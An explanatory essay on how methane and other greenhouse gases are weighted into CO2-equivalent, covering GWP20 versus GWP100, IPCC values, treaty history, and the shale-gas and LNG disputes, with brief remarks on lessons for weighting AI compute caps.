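# Disputes over how to weight greenhouse gases, and what they imply for weighting AI risks

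## How different greenhouse gases are added into one number

To combine greenhouse gases into a single total, governments, companies and scientists multiply the amount of methane, nitrous oxide and each other gas by a weight, then add the results to the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2). The total is in tonnes of CO2-equivalent. The most widely used set of weights counts a tonne of methane as about 28 tonnes of CO2, while another set based on the same physics counts it as about 80. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published weights of both kinds in 1990, and scientists, economists, governments and industries have argued ever since over which to use.

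The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2021), in *The definitive CO2/CH4 comparison post*, attributes about 0.5°C of warming since the late nineteenth century to methane emissions, against 0.75°C for CO2. Most human methane emissions come from energy, farming and waste. A higher weight on methane therefore shifts the burden of cutting emissions from countries that burn a lot of coal and oil to countries with large herds and gas fields.

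Negotiators who wanted to cap several kinds of AI computing power or capability under one total would also need weights, which would determine how much of one kind a signatory could keep by giving up another. Climate policymakers have dealt with this problem for more than thirty years, and they can at least measure the gases they are adding together.

### What a weight does

A law needs weights if it limits the total of several greenhouse gases, but not if it limits each gas separately. To calculate the total, someone has to decide how many tonnes of CO2 a tonne of methane counts as, and that weight determines how much of one gas a country can cut in place of the other. Suppose a country has promised to cut 28 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. If the weight is 28, it can emit 28 million tonnes less CO2, or one million tonnes less methane from its farms, landfills and gas pipes. If the weight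 is 80, cutting 350,000 tonnes of methane would be enough.

*Metrics for methane emissions*, a working paper from the Öko-Institut, a German research institute, explains that before officials can rank measures aimed at different gases by cost, they must make the climate effects of those gases comparable. Modellers face the same problem. *Emulating an Integrated Assessment Model to Project Long-Term Emissions* (2026) describes a tool that finds the cheapest route to an emissions target. The tool could optimise CO2, methane or nitrous oxide separately, but to optimise all three together it needed a single budget in CO2-equivalent, which its builders calculated using the 100-year weight. The paper adds that a cumulative CO2 budget indicates how far the global temperature will rise, but a cumulative methane budget in CO2-equivalent has no meaningful physical interpretation.

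Where CO2-equivalent emissions have a price, the weight given to a gas affects how much its emitters pay. *A Minimal Methanol Backstop for High Electrification Scenarios* (2025), a study of backup fuels for a mostly electric economy, considers a case where 1% of a yearly supply of 200 terawatt-hours of methane leaks. At a weight of 28, the leak comes to 4 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, which costs €1.6 billion at €400 a tonne. At the IPCC's 20-year weight for fossil methane, 82.5, the same leak would count as nearly 12 million tonnes and cost about €4.7 billion. A higher weight benefits anyone paid to remove methane from the air. *Harnessing natural and mechanical airflows for surface-based atmospheric pollutant removal* (2025) notes that switching from the 20-year to the 100-year weight would cut the counted benefit per tonne of methane removed to about a third and roughly triple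 the cost per tonne of CO2-equivalent, although the same amount of gas would reach the removal surfaces.

Countries must use the 100-year weight in their official reports under the Paris Agreement. The United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) restates this rule in *Common metrics to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence of greenhouse gases* (2022). Governments began discussing the subject in 2009, according to the same text, and were still discussing unresolved questions at a workshop in 2023.

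### A gas that accumulates and a gas that does not

Scientists measure the strength of a greenhouse gas by its radiative forcing, the change it causes in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. Schmidt estimates that methane in the air has about 70 times the forcing of the same mass of CO2, or about 126 times if indirect effects are included, such as the ozone that forms when methane breaks down. Adding the gases into one number is difficult partly because they stay in the air for different lengths of time.

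But methane is short-lived. The IPCC puts its lifetime, the time a release takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size, at 11.8 years, give or take 1.8. At that rate, 18% remains after 20 years and almost nothing after a century. CO2 has no single lifetime, because the oceans and the land take up part of a release quickly and the rest more and more slowly. About 60% is still in the air after 20 years and about 40% after 100. Joos, Roth and colleagues (2013), in *Carbon dioxide and climate impulse response functions*, compared a range of carbon-cycle models and found that roughly a quarter of a large release was still in the air after 1,000 years.

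If a source emits one tonne of methane every year, the amount in the air rises for a few decades and then levels off at about 11.8 tonnes, because by then natural processes also remove a tonne a year. When a source emits CO2 at a constant rate, the amount in the air keeps rising over any timescale that matters to policy.

Lynch, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstrating GWP*, used a simple climate model to simulate 200 years of warming from a new methane source emitting 4 million tonnes a year, close to the average emissions of the United Kingdom. Most of the warming came in the first few decades. After that the temperature rose only slowly, as the climate went on adjusting to the earlier rise in forcing. With a constant CO2 source instead, the temperature kept rising roughly in a straight line for as long as the emissions lasted. Figures in the supplement to the IPCC's 2021 chapter,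 *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, imply that warming from a steady methane source grows by only about 12% between year 50 and year 100, while warming from a steady CO2 source roughly doubles.

Methane and CO2 differ even more when emissions fall. Lynch and colleagues also modelled emissions of each gas staying constant for 50 years and then falling to zero over the next 50. A significant part of the warming from methane went away, while the warming from CO2 stayed close to its level when emissions ended.

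Climate scientists say that warming from CO2 depends on the stock, meaning the total people have emitted to date, while warming from methane depends mostly on the flow, meaning the current rate of emissions. Schmidt concludes that halting warming from CO2 takes net-zero emissions, while halting warming from methane takes only stable ones. Stable methane emissions would not quite be enough, however, because warming still rises slowly in the model runs. Research that the IPCC cites finds that the forcing from short-lived gases has to fall by around 0.3% a year to keep the warming they cause constant.

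No fixed weight can therefore make methane and CO2 interchangeable at every date. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (2026) calculates how much CO2 one would have to remove each year to match the forcing effect of removing methane from 2040 onwards. The ratio of CO2 to methane is close to the 20-year weight for the first few decades, then moves towards the 100-year weight later in the century.

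### Calculating the weight

The usual weight is the global warming potential, or GWP. It compares two pulse emissions, meaning one-off releases of a kilogram of each gas on the same day, and adds up the forcing that each causes from that day until a cut-off. The cut-off is the time horizon, H. Fuglestvedt, Reisinger and Korecha (2023), in *Overview*, a presentation by three vice-chairs of IPCC working groups, write it as a ratio of two integrals:

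GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ RF_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ RF_CO2(t) dt

Here RF(t) is the radiative forcing that remains t years after the release. GWP20 and GWP100 use horizons of 20 and 100 years.

A simple calculation comes close to the official methane values. If methane's forcing starts at F and decays with a lifetime of 11.8 years, its sum up to year H is F × 11.8 × (1 − e^(−H/11.8)). For H = 20 the sum is 9.6 F, equivalent to 9.6 years at the initial forcing. For H = 100 it is 11.8 F, only 22% more, because most of the methane has gone by year 20. In models, the same sum for CO2 is equivalent to 14.2 years at its initial forcing by year 20 and 52.4 years by year 100, 3.7 times as much.

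Methane is about 118 times as strong as CO2 at the moment of release, based on the IPCC's figures for forcing per molecule, converted to equal masses. Its 20-year weight is therefore 118 × 9.6 ÷ 14.2, or about 80, and its 100-year weight is 118 × 11.8 ÷ 52.4, or about 27.

The IPCC's own integrals, in trillionths of a watt-year per square metre for each kilogram emitted, are these:

| Time horizon | Methane | CO2 | Methane's weight |
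|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.98 | 0.0243 | 81.2 |
| 100 years | 2.49 | 0.0895 | 27.9 |
| 500 years | 2.50 | 0.314 | 7.95 |

Methane's sum grows by 26% between the first two rows. This is slightly more than in the hand calculation because the IPCC also counts the extra CO2 that land and oceans release when methane warms them. As in the hand calculation, nearly all the fall in the weight, from 81 to 28 to 8, comes from the increase in the CO2 column. A longer horizon counts more of CO2's effect without reducing methane's.

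### The current values

The IPCC's latest full assessment, published in 2021, lists these weights for emissions measured by mass:

| Gas | Lifetime (years) | GWP20 | GWP100 | GWP500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane, fossil | 11.8 | 82.5 ± 25.8 | 29.8 ± 11 | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Methane, non-fossil | 11.8 | 79.7 ± 25.8 | 27.0 ± 11 | 7.2 ± 3.8 |
| Nitrous oxide | 109 | 273 ± 118 | 273 ± 130 | 130 ± 64 |
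| HFC-32 (a refrigerant) | 5.4 | 2,693 ± 842 | 771 ± 292 | 220 ± 87 |
| PFC-14 (an industrial gas) | 50,000 | 5,301 ± 1,395 | 7,380 ± 2,430 | 10,587 ± 3,692 |

The time horizon matters most for gases that last a very short or very long time in the atmosphere. Nitrous oxide has the same weight at 20 and 100 years. PFC-14 outlasts CO2, and its weight rises as the horizon lengthens.

Methane has two rows, fossil and non-fossil, because it eventually turns into CO2. That CO2 is new to the atmosphere if the methane came from a gas well, but a cow's methane contains carbon that grass recently took from the air. The supplement's 27.9 is a third value, and the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* explains that it excludes the CO2 that methane becomes. The non-fossil value is lower still because part of the cow's carbon never returns to the air as CO2. Collins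 and Frame (2021), in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis*, advise using the fossil value only where the inventory does not already count the leaked carbon elsewhere, since otherwise the same carbon would be counted twice.

Scientists revise these weights as the science changes, and a weight can stay almost constant because larger revisions happen to nearly cancel. Collins and Frame break down the change in methane's 100-year weight since the previous assessment, from 28.5 to 27.9. Higher background concentrations and new forcing calculations raised it to 35.2. Adjustments for how the lower atmosphere responds then lowered it to 30.4, revised chemistry to 27.7 and a revised lifetime to 26.4, before a new estimate of the carbon-cycle response raised it to 27.9. All of these changes were within the stated uncertainty of ±11, which is about 40% of the value.

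### The choices inside a weight

Better measurement would narrow those ranges, but it would not settle which weight to use. The IPCC declines to recommend one, saying that the right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. In its glossary, which Fuglestvedt and colleagues reproduce, the IPCC lists five ways weights can differ: the effect they compare, whether they measure that effect at one date or sum it over a period, the length of the time horizon, whether the emission is a single pulse or continues, and the baseline.

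Gases can be compared by the forcing they cause or by effects further along the causal chain, such as temperature, sea level or economic damage. People care more about the later effects, but each step along the chain requires another model and adds uncertainty. The choice of effect also changes the gases' relative weights. Short-lived gases count for more in sea-level rise than in temperature, because the ocean keeps expanding long after the forcing has faded.

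The weight given to a short-lived gas depends heavily on whether its effect is summed over a period or measured at a single date. Only 0.02% of a methane pulse is left after 100 years, so a weight based on its direct forcing in that year alone would be close to zero. Summing the forcing over the whole century gives a weight of 27. The global temperature change potential (GTP) compares warming at a chosen date. Because warming fades more slowly than forcing, the GTP of non-fossil methane is still 4.7 at year 100.

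Most of the public argument has been about the time horizon, which Joos and colleagues call the "most important and subjective choice" in calculating a GWP. Governments chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Switching to 20 years would roughly triple methane's weight, a far bigger change than any scientific revision between the last two assessments.

A GWP compares one pulse of emissions with another, but real policies tend to change emissions permanently. Collins and Frame imagine a country that permanently cuts its methane emissions by 50 million tonnes a year. Under GWP100, this is equivalent to permanently cutting CO2 emissions by 1,350 million tonnes a year. A one-time avoided release of 150 billion tonnes of CO2 would also match the methane cut. All three actions have similar effects after 100 years, but the yearly CO2 cut does less than the other two to lower peak warming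 before then, because its benefit builds up gradually.

The baseline is the easiest choice to overlook. Methane from a herd of cattle that has stayed the same size for decades keeps the planet warmer than it would be without the herd, but it has added very little to the temperature of twenty years ago. GWP* gives such a herd a low figure because it weights methane mainly by how its emission rate has changed over about 20 years, whereas GWP100 counts every tonne of methane the herd emits each year as 27 tonnes of CO2.

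## The case for keeping the 100-year weight

Scientists published the first 100-year weights in 1990 as an illustration, and governments made them the rule within seven years. The strongest arguments for keeping GWP100 rest on how much climate law and accounting now depends on it.

### From illustration to treaty rule

In *Historical Overview and Background*, a 2014 talk to climate negotiators, Keith Shine called himself partly "to blame" for the GWP. Shine, a meteorologist at the University of Reading, had led the chapter of the IPCC's 1990 report that introduced it. He reminded the negotiators that the chapter was cautious and drew on a very small literature. According to the chapter, there was no universally accepted way to combine all the relevant factors in one number, and its simple approach was meant "to illustrate the difficulties inherent in the concept". It presented horizons of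 20, 100 and 500 years as "candidates for discussion", without "any special significance".

Negotiators heard about some of the problems with GWPs early on, in a United Nations note to the committee preparing the climate convention's first meetings. The note reviewed the existing studies and was meant to start a discussion.

The 100-year horizon then became the standard in three steps, according to the UNFCCC. In 1995 governments said that countries could use GWPs to add up their gases, but that those doing so should use the 100-year values, with the option of showing another horizon as well. In 1996 they decided that any use of GWPs should be based on 100 years. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries on a basket of six gases, and an accompanying decision adopted the 100-year values from the IPCC's second report. A tonne of methane therefore counted as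 21 tonnes of CO2. It would have counted as 56 tonnes over 20 years and 6.5 over 500.

Shine saw no compelling scientific argument for preferring 100 years to the other horizons, and wondered whether it was chosen for Kyoto simply because it was the middle value. He called the use of GWP100 "arguably" an "accident of birth". When governments needed a weight, the GWP was the only kind that the IPCC had assessed. The IPCC pursued no alternatives in its first three reports, and in the fourth, in 2007, it discussed the GTP without giving values for it. Shine suspected that a certain "mutual satisfaction" between the IPCC and policymakers had discouraged both from looking further.

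The IPCC's 2013 assessment finally printed GTP values next to the GWPs, but it did not favour a 100-year horizon either, as a briefing for the Climate and Clean Air Coalition points out (CCAC, 2014).

*The Global Warming Potential is Inconsistent with the Physics of Climate Change* calls the GWP arbitrary and unphysical, and adds that Shine, the lead author of the 1990 chapter, has voiced the same doubts. He has, but his conclusions in 2014 were more mixed. He thought there was "nothing uniquely good" about GWP100, though he also said that it had made climate policy for several gases possible, that people generally regarded it as cost-effective, and that replacing it would have costs of its own.

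### What the defenders can say

Most people who use these weights compile national inventories, run carbon markets or write company reports, rather than model the climate. The IPCC's *Global Warming Potentials and Other Metrics for Comparing Different Emissions* (2007) describes how a common weight lets each country or industry choose its own mix of cuts within an overall limit, without a central planner deciding which gas to cut where. That works only if everyone can look up the same number and multiply by it.

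A GWP is also fairly easy to calculate and check. Scientists calculate it from how strongly the gas traps heat, how long it lasts, and how quickly CO2 leaves the air. For a GTP, they must also estimate how quickly the oceans take up heat and how strongly the climate responds to forcing, which makes the result less certain. In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC put the uncertainty in methane's 100-year GWP at about ±40%, and in its 100-year GTP at about ±75%.

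The same assessment shows that choices experts dispute affect a GWP less than a GTP. Lengthening the horizon from 20 to 100 years cut methane's GWP from 84 to 28 and its GTP from 67 to 4. Counting the extra CO2 that land and oceans release when methane warms them raised the 100-year GWP from 28 to 34 and the 100-year GTP from 4 to 11. If officials are bound to get some of these choices wrong, using the GWP makes the resulting errors in methane's weight proportionally smaller.

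The best scientific argument for GWP100 is that it also works for lasting changes in emissions, although its formula compares one-off releases. Suppose a source emits one kilogram of methane every year for a century. The forcing in year 100 comes from the latest kilogram at nearly full strength, the previous year's kilogram slightly weakened, and so on back to the first, which has almost gone. Adding up these remnants gives the same total as following a single kilogram through 100 years of decay:

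RF_steady(H) = ∫₀ᴴ RF_pulse(t) dt

The right-hand side is the sum from which the GWP is calculated. Methane's GWP100 is therefore also the forcing in year 100 from emitting a fixed amount of methane every year, divided by the forcing from emitting the same amount of CO2 every year. Because temperature follows forcing, with a delay, the permanent cuts in Collins and Frame's example had similar effects after a century. Shine notes that the GWP is linked to the eventual temperature change from sustained emissions, but stresses that the link holds only in specific circumstances.

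This gives GWP100 a clear physical meaning, which critics who call it unphysical tend to overlook. But the equation holds for any horizon. GWP20, for example, gives the ratio of forcings 20 years after a permanent change, though it matches temperature less closely because the climate has had less time to respond. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why anyone should care most about year 100.

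Simplicity is likewise a good reason to prefer a GWP to a GTP, but it does not favour 100 years over 20. GWP20 needs the same inputs as GWP100, and the IPCC's 2013 estimate of the uncertainty for methane was slightly smaller for GWP20, at 30%. Economists have supplied a partial reason for choosing 100 years, since GWP100 gives methane roughly the weight it would get if people discounted future harm at about 3% a year, but nobody at Kyoto chose it on those grounds.

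Shine also argued in 2014 that the Kyoto Protocol had no specific climate target, so it was hard to call GWP100 either suitable or unsuitable for it. This defence weakened a year later, when the Paris Agreement set a goal of holding warming well below 2°C and so gave governments a standard for judging the metric.

### How governments froze and updated the values

Even with the 100-year horizon unchanged, the IPCC has revised methane's weight in every assessment since the one that Kyoto used. Michael Gillenwater collects the values in *What is a Global Warming Potential?* (2010, since updated), a guide for people who compile emissions accounts. The last column below applies each 100-year value to 4 million tonnes of methane a year, which Lynch and colleagues took as close to the United Kingdom's average emissions.

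| IPCC assessment | Methane, 20 years | Methane, 100 years | Nitrous oxide, 100 years | 4 million tonnes of methane, in million tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 56 | 21 | 310 | 84 |
| Third (2001) | 62 | 23 | 296 | 92 |
| Fourth (2007) | 72 | 25 | 298 | 100 |
| Fifth (2013) | 84 | 28 | 265 | 112 |
| Sixth (2021) | 81.2 | 27.9 | 273 | 112 |

The reported methane total of a country this size would rise by 28 million tonnes, or a third, between the second assessment and the fifth, even if nothing changed on its farms or in its gas pipes. The fall in the weight of nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertiliser, would offset some of that rise in the national total.

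Revising the weights causes trouble when a government or company has already made a promise. Gillenwater compares it to moving the net after a player has kicked the ball. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 and 4 million tonnes of methane. With a methane weight of 21, its total is 184 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent. It promises a 10% cut and achieves it entirely by burning less coal, which reduces its CO2 emissions by 18.4 million tonnes. If the weight then rises to 28, its starting total becomes 212 million tonnes, and the same cut is only 8.7%. For a neighbour that started with identical emissions and met its 10% promise by cutting methane, the cut would rise to 11.6%. If officials applied the new weight to current emissions but forgot to recalculate the starting year, the first country would appear to have increased its emissions by 5%.

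Governments avoided this by changing the values only between rounds of targets. Kyoto's first round ran from 2008 to 2012 and used a methane value of 21 throughout, although the IPCC had already raised its value to 23 and then 25. Governments used 25 in the second round, from 2013 to 2020, and developed countries used it in their annual inventories from 2015.

Decision 18/CMA.1, adopted under the Paris Agreement in 2018, requires countries to report emissions totals using the 100-year values from the IPCC's 2013 assessment, or from a later one if governments agree to adopt it. In 2021 governments added that countries should ignore the separate, higher value of 30 for fossil methane, so a tonne of methane from a leaking gas pipe counts as 28 tonnes of CO2, the same as a tonne from a cow.

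The IPCC's 2013 assessment gave two 100-year weights for methane, 28 and 34. The IPCC thought the method behind 34 was likely better because it treated methane and CO2 consistently, but governments adopted 28. Eight years later, the IPCC's new estimate was 27.9, even though it included the effect that had produced 34. If governments had adopted 34, a country with Britain's methane emissions would have had to raise its reported methane total to 136 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent and later correct it back to 112 million. Officials who prefer to update slowly could fairly cite this episode, though the old and new numbers agreed by luck.

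More revisions are likely, partly because every weight is a comparison with CO2, which Fuglestvedt (2014) called "a moving target" in a talk. A new estimate of how CO2 behaves changes the weight of every other gas. The weights also change with the atmosphere, because each additional tonne of CO2 adds less forcing as CO2 builds up. Research cited in the IPCC's 2013 assessment suggests that methane's 100-year weight would rise by 10 to 20% by 2100 if emissions follow a low or middle path, even if scientists learned nothing new.

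### Is stability a merit of this weight?

People who want to keep GWP100 often say it allows comparisons between countries and across decades. An investor commenting under Gillenwater's guide wrote that "comparability trumps accuracy", and wanted all companies to use the same values even if newer ones were better. The same investor also asked companies to report each gas separately. If they do, the argument for never changing the weight is much weaker, because anyone can recalculate an old inventory's total from the tonnes of methane it lists. Emissions records from the 1990s were still usable after methane's GWP100 rose from 21 to 25 and then to 28.

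Promises are harder to convert, because a target, permit or contract written in CO2-equivalent changes its meaning when the weight changes, as in the example of the two imaginary countries. The bigger the change, the more people gain or lose by it. Updating methane's 100-year value from 21 to 28 raised its weight by a third, whereas switching to the 20-year value would now triple it. The benefit of a better weight has to justify that disruption, and the benefit may not be large. The IPCC's 2013 assessment found that, under idealised conditions, using an imperfect weight adds relatively little to the global cost of cutting emissions.

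Stability is a real advantage, but any weight gains it once governments have built targets on it. If the Kyoto negotiators had picked 20 years, officials would now be defending GWP20 with the same arguments. GWP20 would have needed slightly more revision, since methane's 20-year value rose by half between the second and fifth assessments. That small difference is the only part of the stability argument specific to GWP100.

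The argument therefore applies mainly to changing an existing agreement. It supports giving long notice and starting a new weight with a new round of targets. It does not apply to a first agreement, such as one on AI computing power, because there is no established weight to protect. Its negotiators might take a warning from the 1990 report, whose illustrative method became the basis for counting Kyoto targets seven years later.

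### The UN talks on common metrics

Governments have discussed replacing GWP100 on and off since 2009, under the name "common metrics". Developing countries started the discussions, according to *Introduction*, a history that Javier Hanna presented for the climate convention's secretariat in 2023. In 2008 a country speaking for the G77 and China, the main developing-country bloc, asked for the topic to be put on the agenda of the convention's scientific advisory body (SBSTA). The first consultations, in 2009, were inconclusive. In 2011 SBSTA acknowledged that GWP100 had limitations for short-lived gases, but also that GWPs were still useful.

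Since then governments have mostly postponed the decision. They ordered a study of which weight to use in a third round of Kyoto targets, then decided in 2016 to return to it only if talks on such a round began, but those talks never began. From 2016 they also paused the wider discussion until the Paris rules were agreed, and they chose GWP100 in those rules before the discussion could resume.

A narrower dispute arose in June 2022 over whether countries should also follow the Paris rule in their reports under the older climate convention. The UNFCCC draft of 10 June restated the rule. By 14 June the same paragraph was in square brackets, which negotiators use for wording that some governments have not accepted, and so was a draft decision for that year's climate conference. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–16 June 2022* (2022) describes a wider disagreement over reporting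 under the convention. Many developed countries wanted to finish the remaining items so that they could concentrate on the Paris Agreement, and were disappointed when several carried over.

Governments settled that dispute in November 2022 by agreeing that all countries would use the 2013 assessment's 100-year values under the convention too, by the end of 2024. Any country may add a supplementary total based on another metric, such as the GTP, if it states which values it used. At the same session, governments postponed the general discussion to 2027.

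As of 2026, governments are therefore not negotiating common metrics, but they are due to take the subject up again in June 2027. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice* (2026), on the June session, shows no item on common metrics, and the session did not forward one to November. Separately, governments must consider by 2028 whether to update the values, when they review the Paris reporting rules. The 2021 values may well still be the newest available for that decision, because the IPCC's next assessment had no agreed timetable as of the June 2026 session.

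Adopting them would hardly change methane's contribution to national totals. The 4 million tonnes a year that now count as 112 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent would count as 108 to 112 million. With the 20-year values from the same assessment, they would count as about 320 million.

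## The case for a 20-year weight: shale gas and liquefied natural gas

Supporters of a 20-year weight hold that warming in the next few decades is the urgent danger, that methane drives much of it, and that GWP100 understates methane's contribution. Robert Howarth, an ecologist at Cornell University, has made this argument since 2011 in a dispute over natural gas, which is mostly methane. Burning gas releases a little over half as much CO2 as burning coal for the same heat, but some gas escapes unburned on its way from the well. Whether switching from coal to gas helps the climate therefore depends partly on how much gas leaks and how heavily the leaked methane is weighted.

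### Why the next few decades

Howarth and Jacobson (2026) argue in *The scientific importance of GWP20 as a policy and communication tool* that near-term warming could do damage that later cooling would not undo. The oceans and the land now absorb about half of the CO2 people emit. A warmer Arctic, a drier Amazon and slower ocean circulation could all reduce that share. Warming from methane would then leave extra CO2 in the air long after the methane had gone.

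This is a good reason to care about the short term, because a GWP only adds up forcing and leaves out irreversible changes. But it is not a reason to choose 20 years in particular. The world could cross a threshold for such changes in 15 years or in 60, and CO2 emitted today would contribute to the warming in both cases.

Howarth and Jacobson also appeal to methane's share of past warming. They say that ending all human methane emissions today would remove 40% of the warming that methane and CO2 have caused together in less than 20 years. An equivalent cut in CO2 would take more than a century to do the same. The 40% is optimistic, since it is methane's entire share and some of the gas would still be in the air after 20 years, but cutting methane does reduce warming much faster than cutting CO2.

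In a 2023 letter, Howarth pointed out that President Biden always described methane as more than 80 times as powerful as CO2, a 20-year figure, while federal agencies went on using GWP100 (Howarth Lab, 2023).

### The shale gas dispute of 2011

Companies extract shale gas by forcing water into rock at high pressure. When the water flows back up the well, it brings gas with it. Howarth, Santoro and Ingraffea (2011), in *Methane and the greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas from shale formations*, estimated how much of a well's lifetime production escapes at each stage:

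| Stage | Conventional gas | Shale gas |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the well | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Venting and leaks at the well site | 0.3 to 1.9% | 0.3 to 1.9% |
| Clearing liquids from the well | 0 to 0.26% | 0 to 0.26% |
| Processing | 0 to 0.19% | 0 to 0.19% |
| Pipelines, storage tanks and delivery to customers | 1.4 to 3.6% | 1.4 to 3.6% |
| Total | 1.7 to 6.0% | 3.6 to 7.9% |

They weighted methane at 105 over 20 years and 33 over 100 years, based on modelling that included its effects on airborne particles. The IPCC's values at the time were 72 and 25. Over 20 years, they estimated that shale gas was at least 20% worse than coal for the same heat, and perhaps more than twice as bad. Over 100 years, their estimates ranged from 18% better than deep-mined coal to 15% worse than surface-mined coal.

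Howarth and his co-authors admitted that their data on newly fractured wells were poor, and they called for more direct measurements. Many of the values came from PowerPoint slides shown at government workshops.

The main published rebuttal was *A commentary on "The greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas in shale formations"* by Cathles, Brown and colleagues (2011), a group that included three of Howarth's colleagues at Cornell. They thought the 7.9% was about three times too high. Much of the 1.9% loss that Howarth's team estimated from finishing a well came from one gas field, the Haynesville in Louisiana, where the team put the loss from returning water alone at 3.2%. Cathles and his co-authors argued that the team had mistaken the rate at which new wells produced gas for the rate at which they vented it. They added that venting that much would waste roughly a million dollars' worth of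 gas in about ten days and create a risk of explosion. They put the loss from finishing a well at about 0.2%, and total leakage at 0.9 to 2.2%.

They also objected to comparing the fuels by the heat they produce, since American coal goes almost entirely to power stations. A modern gas plant turns about 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity, compared with about 30% for an old coal plant. Using these efficiencies, a lower leakage rate and a 100-year weight, they estimated that gas had between a third and a half of coal's effect on the climate.

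Cathles and colleagues argued that a 20-year horizon is too short to show the most important difference in comparing the fuels, which is that CO2 accumulates and methane does not. They accepted that someone might choose 20 years out of fear of irreversible change, but they believed that gas does less harm than coal over both 20 and 100 years, so switching to it would reduce that danger too. In a 2012 reply, Howarth, Santoro and Ingraffea stood by their leak estimates, the 20-year horizon and the comparison by heat.

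Per unit of gas, the CO2-equivalent of the leaked methane was about eleven times as high in Howarth's worst case as in the case Cathles preferred. Their leak rates differed by a factor of 3.6 and their weights by a factor of 3.2, so leaks accounted for slightly more of the gap.

Later measurements mostly fell between the two groups' ranges. *Is LNG dirtier than coal?* (Storrow, 2024) cites a 2018 study by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American campaign group with its own scientists, which found that 2.3% of the gas escaped during production. This was 60% more than the government's estimate but well below Howarth's lowest figure for shale gas. *How one methane scientist influenced Biden's pause on LNG approvals* (Clark, 2024) reports that Howarth's own 2022 review found an average of 2.6% before local distribution. Rates differ widely between gas fields, however, and Storrow also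 cites a 2023 study that found rates from 0.65% to 66.2%.

If 2.3 or 2.6% of the gas leaks, the time horizon determines whether gas or coal is better for heating. By the rebuttal's own calculations, gas is better than coal for heat if less than 5.5% leaks under the 100-year methane weight of 33, but only if less than 2% leaks under the 20-year weight of 105. For electricity, replacing an old coal plant with a new gas plant would be better under either weight.

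### Liquefied gas compared with coal

The United States began exporting large amounts of gas by ship in 2016 and was the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas (LNG) by 2022. To make LNG, companies cool gas until it turns liquid, which takes a lot of energy, and then load it onto tankers that burn some of the cargo as fuel. Howarth (2024), in *The greenhouse gas footprint of liquefied natural gas*, added up emissions from the well to the foreign power station and compared them with those of coal mined near where it is burned. These are his figures for each megajoule (MJ) of heat in the fuel, with totals in grams of CO2-equivalent:

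| | CO2 (g) | Methane (g) | Total, methane weight 82.5 | Total, methane weight 29.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNG | 83.1 | 0.93 | 160 | 111 |
| Coal | 102.4 | 0.21 | 120 | 109 |

With the 20-year weight, LNG's total is 83.1 + 0.93 × 82.5, or about 160, which is 33% higher than coal's. With the 100-year weight, it is only 2% higher. Switching from coal to LNG cuts CO2 by 19.3 grams and adds 0.72 grams of methane, so the two totals are equal when a gram of methane counts as 19.3 ÷ 0.72, or about 27, grams of CO2. With the Kyoto weight of 21, LNG's total would have been 4% lower than coal's.

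A GWP equals the ratio of forcings from constant emissions at the end of the horizon, so the 33% also applies to a buyer who burns LNG steadily instead of coal. The LNG would be causing 33% more forcing than coal after 20 years, and 2% more after a century. If the buyer stopped after 20 years, most of the extra methane would disappear over the following decades, while the saving in CO2 would last much longer.

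### Leaks, ships and power stations

Howarth's result depends on assumptions besides the time horizon, and the leak rate matters most. He assumed that 2.8% of the gas escapes before it reaches the liquefaction plant. This figure comes from aerial surveys of the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, which supplies much of the gas for export. In a 2019 study, the US Department of Energy (DOE) assumed 0.7% for the American supply chain and found that LNG shipped to Asia caused 2 to 54% less warming than local coal, even over 20 years.

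Efficiency matters almost as much. Howarth compared the fuels by heat, although his own calculation assumes that the LNG goes to power stations. DOE's study used an efficiency of 46.4% for gas plants, and 37% is the upper figure for coal plants in Howarth's 2011 work. Recalculating his 2024 totals with different leak rates and efficiencies gives these approximate results for LNG relative to coal:

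| Assumptions | Methane weight 82.5 | Methane weight 29.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Howarth's figures, by heat | 33% worse | 2% worse |
| Leak rate of 2.28%, by heat | 24% worse | 2% better |
| Leak rate of 0.7%, by heat | 4% better | 13% better |
| Leak rate of 2.8%, electricity, gas plant 46.4% efficient, coal plant 37% | 6% worse | 19% better |
| Leak rate of 2.8%, electricity, gas plant 60% efficient, coal plant 37% | 18% better | 37% better |

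LNG is worse than coal under both weights only in the first row. In two of the other rows, which fuel is worse depends on the weight. A 2015 Carnegie Mellon study, which Storrow describes, found that the comparison also depends on how the fuel is used. Even with a leak rate of 3%, LNG emitted 32% less than coal when used for electricity, but 4% more over the short term when used for industrial heat.

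Shipping has a smaller effect. With the 20-year weight, Howarth found LNG 28% worse than coal on the shortest route, from the Gulf of Mexico to Britain, and 46% worse on the longest, to Shanghai avoiding the Panama Canal. With the 100-year weight, LNG was as bad as coal on the short route and 12% worse on the long one. The type of tanker made little difference to the total. Newer engines burn less fuel but emit some unburned methane.

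None of these figures shows what LNG actually replaces. An importing country might burn it instead of coal, or instead of building wind and solar power. Sara Hastings-Simon of the University of Calgary told Storrow that India could cut emissions by switching from coal to gas, but would first have to build expensive infrastructure that might lock it into using gas for decades.

### The study and the pause in export approvals

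Howarth released a first version of the LNG study in October 2023, before peer review. He told Clark that the environmental campaigner Bill McKibben had said waiting would mean missing the government's coming decisions on exports. In December, 170 scientists asked President Biden to reject new export terminals, arguing that LNG was "at least 24 percent worse for the climate than coal". The following month, Biden paused new approvals of exports to countries without a free-trade agreement with the United States.

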